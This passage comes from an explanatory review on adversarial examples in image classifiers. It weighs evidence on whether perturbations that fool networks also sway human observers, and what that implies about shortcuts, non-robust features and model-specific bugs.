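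A search that can choose any image can pick one with u = −1 and v = 3, which the network classifies as a cat and the person sees as a dog. A second network that relies on a different irrelevant feature would make different mistakes, so a search for images on which the two networks disagree would find some that the first classifies as people do and others that the second does.

The two experiments also covered different regions of image space. Gaziv and colleagues mostly stayed within a fixed distance of a real photograph. Reznik and colleagues searched well beyond the region around photographs where adversarial training directly controls a network's answers. Reznik's group sees no contradiction with the earlier results, which they take to show that robust networks and people share some sensitivities, not that the two agree on the category of every image.

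The networks also differed. Gaziv and colleagues got their strongest results from a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget, while Reznik and colleagues tested only networks trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Because Gaziv and colleagues found that ℓ∞ training gave weaker control over people's answers, the type of adversarial training could explain some of the disagreement. Making controversial images with the ℓ2 networks would test this.

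## What human susceptibility implies about the cause

The experiments on people have inspired two opposed arguments about the cause of adversarial vulnerability. The argument from immunity runs as follows:

1. Perturbations that fool networks do not move people.
2. Networks must therefore use cues that people do not use.
3. The intended solution is the one people use, so these cues are unintended.
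4. The cues are therefore shortcuts.

The argument from susceptibility starts from the opposite observation:

1. Perturbations made to fool networks move people in the same direction.
2. The perturbations must therefore carry information about the category that human vision also uses.
3. The cues are therefore not just artefacts, patterns that the networks' own processing creates.

Veerabadran and colleagues thought that if the perturbations influenced people, the case for networks as models of human perception would be stronger. If people were unaffected, they thought the result would expose a brittleness in networks that researchers should fix before trusting networks with perceptual decisions.

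### Immune or only less sensitive

Adversarial attacks slightly bias people's judgments towards the attack's target, so people are not strictly immune. The effect is far smaller than in networks, but a smaller effect, unlike strict immunity, doesn't show that people and networks use different cues, because they may use the same cue and give it different weights.

Suppose an observer adds up evidence from an animal's shape and fine texture, each worth +1 for "dog" or −1 for "cat". A network weights shape by 1 and texture by 3, while a person weights them by 1 and 0.05. An ordinary dog scores 4 for the network and 1.05 for the person. If an attacker reverses the texture, the network's score falls to −2 and its answer becomes "cat". The person's score falls only to 0.95, so the person still sees a dog.

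If the person now sees both copies and is asked which looks more like a cat, only the texture can favour one of them, because the shape is the same in both. The texture gives the person a faint reason to choose the altered copy. Veerabadran and colleagues describe their results similarly, with the visible object as the predominant signal and the perturbation as a subordinate one that influences networks much more than people.

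Even if adversarial examples never fooled people, that would not show that networks use cues people don't. The perturbation might be too faint for the eye to see or the screen to display. It might also exploit a bug in the network and contain no cue at all. Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations almost never fool a second network, so if they also failed to fool a person, we would learn little about which cues the first network uses.

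### Cues that people ignore

The argument from immunity also assumes that designers do not want a network to use cues that people do not use, which Geirhos and colleagues point out is not always true. In medicine, for example, designers may want a network to do better than people. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that predictive patterns of this fragile kind are widespread in medical images and that people generally cannot recognise them. Doctors would overlook both a pattern that comes from one hospital's scanner, which is a shortcut, and one that comes from the disease and holds in every hospital, which is knowledge they lack.

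Researchers had tended to treat non-robust features either as noise or as real patterns in the data. According to a 2020 argument from the philosophy of science, some may instead be artefacts, which arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. Artefacts are systematic and can be informative. For example, the Doppler effect makes a train's horn seem to drop in pitch as the train passes. A naive listener might conclude that the horn itself has changed, but someone who understands the effect can use it to measure speed, as weather forecasters do with approaching storms.

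An artefact's usefulness can depend on the purpose. When a sum of smooth waves approximates a signal with a sudden jump, it overshoots beside the jump, however many waves it includes. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. It could help someone time heartbeats but mislead someone who needs the voltage to calibrate a pacemaker. Similarly, non-robust features might predict a label and still support false conclusions about the object.

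The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that it is hard to justify trusting only the features that people find natural. He defined "grue" to mean green before a certain time and blue after it. If that time is still in the future, every emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because the word is entrenched in their practices.

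W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped people's sense of similarity, which gives them some reason to trust it. But he expected scientists in mature fields to stop relying on that sense and use whatever features best support prediction and discovery. A feature that no person can see might therefore be worth studying scientifically. Some animals have four types of colour receptor and see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people cannot.

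Under the 2020 argument, researchers should work out which architectures and training choices produce which features, then check whether a feature also appears under quite different methods. A feature that appears under several independent methods is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. By this test, the evidence on non-robust features is mixed. Li, Wang and colleagues found that these features were useful mainly to networks trained on labels, which counts against them. But human vision is a very different method, so the slight lean that Veerabadran and colleagues measured in people counts in favour of at least some of them.

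### Cues that people share

The argument from susceptibility is reasonable, but it does not show that the cues people share with models are the intended ones, because people and animals also learn unintended cues. Geirhos and colleagues compare shortcut learning to a student who memorises a textbook, does well on a multiple-choice exam and cannot apply the material to a new problem. They also mention the blocking effect. Once an animal has learned that a flash of light predicts food, it sometimes fails to learn a second cue that predicts food equally well.

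Human vision also uses context. People recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, although Geirhos and colleagues note that missing context affects people's answers much less than networks'.

People and networks could share a shortcut. In Nakkiran's example, an attack makes a picture of a dog bluer, and so more like a plane to a network. A person who has to say which of two dog pictures looks more like a plane might also choose the bluer one. The perturbation would then carry real information about the category, and both the person and the network would be using it. But the cue would reflect the sky around planes rather than the planes themselves, so it would fail for a plane in a hangar.

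People and models can also lean toward the same answer because of different cues. Geirhos and colleagues warn against assuming that similar performance implies a similar strategy, and Reznik and colleagues similarly note that transfer can result from only a partial correspondence between two systems. Human susceptibility undermines Zhang and colleagues' appeal to human immunity, but it doesn't show whether the cues are shortcuts.

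### Why adversarially trained networks are a special case

Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks can change what most people report, but this is weaker evidence for shared cues than it might seem. Adversarial training affects which cues a network uses, favouring patterns that take a larger change to reverse. People are also stable under small changes, so these are the patterns they are most likely to use.

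Strong transfer to people from these networks is therefore evidence about the cues that remain after adversarial training. But the vulnerability of standard networks depends largely on cues that this training suppresses. Consistent with this, Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from a standard network with the same architecture and perturbation budget had almost no effect on people.

The selection is also imperfect. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched for images that differed as much as possible from an original at a chosen stage of a network while leaving the network's response unchanged. People recognised the images from an adversarially trained network significantly more often than those from a standard one, but the advantage shrank when the chosen stage was deeper in the network.

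*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) measured how closely, image by image, decisions decoded from neural networks agreed with decisions decoded from recordings of two areas of the macaque visual system. Nine adversarially trained networks agreed closely with one another but diverged from the monkeys' brains. Adversarial training can therefore make networks rely on shared cues that differ from the ones primates use.

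### Errors under random noise

A geometric argument suggests that people must have adversarial examples of their own. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* starts with a linear classifier and a clean image that it gets right. If random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ makes the classifier err on a share μ of noisy copies, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

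d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the bell-curve function from the example of the two spheres. Take σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%:

1. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the decision boundary can cause an error. That part has a standard deviation of 0.1, however many pixels the image has.
2. On a bell curve, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The boundary must therefore be 2.33 × 0.1 ≈ 0.23 away.
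3. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the noise as a whole has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54.

The nearest error is about 24 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is. Real networks are not linear, but most of the test images the researchers examined came close to this prediction. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189.

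The isoperimetric inequality applies to any classifier, whatever the shape of the set of images it gets wrong. Veerabadran and colleagues note that this reasoning should apply to people, who also make mistakes. Suppose a person misreads 1% of the copies of a 224 × 224 photograph with added noise of σ = 0.2, or about 51 levels on the 0–255 scale. At least half of those copies would then be within a distance of 0.47 of an image that the person gets wrong. Spread evenly across the image, a change of that size would alter each color value by about a third of a level.

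This conclusion assumes that a person always gives the same answer to the same image, but real observers vary from moment to moment. If the 1% came from slips equally likely on every copy, there might be no image that the person reliably gets wrong, and the inequality would guarantee nothing. Even without such slips, the guarantee would cover only noisy photographs, not clean ones.

If people do have errors this close, vulnerability alone is not a sign of shortcuts, because the argument holds whatever caused the errors. The argument also does not imply that people and networks err on the same images, so people could resist every perturbation made for a network and still be vulnerable to others.

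### Vulnerabilities private to one observer

Kriegeskorte (2015) suggested that adversarial perturbations might exploit the peculiarities of a single brain, so an image made to fool one person would not fool another. He thought adversarial examples were probably inevitable for any system, natural or artificial, that has to generalise from limited experience to a vast range of inputs.

An attacker using the usual method to construct an adversarial example for a person would need to know all the relevant connections in that person's brain and hold the image precisely still on the retina. Kriegeskorte adds that vision evolved to work under natural conditions, not to withstand an attacker with that much knowledge.

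Guo and colleagues came closest to a direct test by attacking single recording sites in monkeys. They designed the perturbations with a model that needed about 100,000 recorded responses, and the daily sessions averaged five hours. These perturbations affected the sites much more than random noise or blends with other photographs did. The researchers think this is why earlier work underestimated how sensitive neurons are. Tests on people could miss private vulnerabilities for the same reason.

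Guo and colleagues asked how perception can be so robust when individual neurons are so sensitive. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that this is a puzzle only if a few neurons determine which category an animal sees. They argue that robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system, so we can't infer anything from these recordings about how robust perception is as a whole. An attack on a large population of neurons could still succeed, but nobody has the recordings needed to design one.

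This makes comparisons between people and networks uneven. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, networks did worst on the images made to target them, but nobody made images to target individual participants. Failures specific to individual people would not explain the whole gap, however, because even untargeted networks fell short of the agreement between people.

### What each account predicts

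The main accounts of adversarial examples make different predictions about perturbations designed for standard networks.

| Account | Prediction for people | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | People lean towards the target only if they use the same shortcut | The cues that attacks reverse keep predicting the category when conditions change |
| Model-specific bugs | People do not lean towards the target | A lean that remains after controls for noise and distortion |
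| Superposition | People lean towards the target if their features overlap as the network's do, or if the attack adds real evidence for the target | Transfer that does not depend on how features overlap |
| Shared image statistics | People lean towards the target, even when the networks' architectures differ | No lean when a perturbation changes only those statistics |

The bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found in people's choices is evidence that bugs are not the only explanation for adversarial vulnerability. Bugs could still account for much of the difference between people and networks.

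Shared image statistics most directly predict people's lean toward the adversarial class, including why it appears with both convolutional and self-attention networks. Superposition is also compatible with the lean. Stevinson and colleagues argue that models trained on similar data develop similar patterns of interference, and people see many of the same kinds of object as networks do. But nobody has measured whether features overlap in the human brain as they do in a network.

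Researchers can't derive a firm prediction about people from the shortcut account until they specify the cue and whether people use it. The account is also compatible with people and networks responding to the same image statistics, because a shared statistic can still fail when conditions change. To test whether a shared statistic is a shortcut, researchers would have to isolate a pattern that biases people, then measure how well it predicts the category in photographs from new places and cameras. The pattern would be a shared shortcut if it stopped predicting the category there, whereas continued success would suggest that people and networks are both sensitive to something more stable about the objects.
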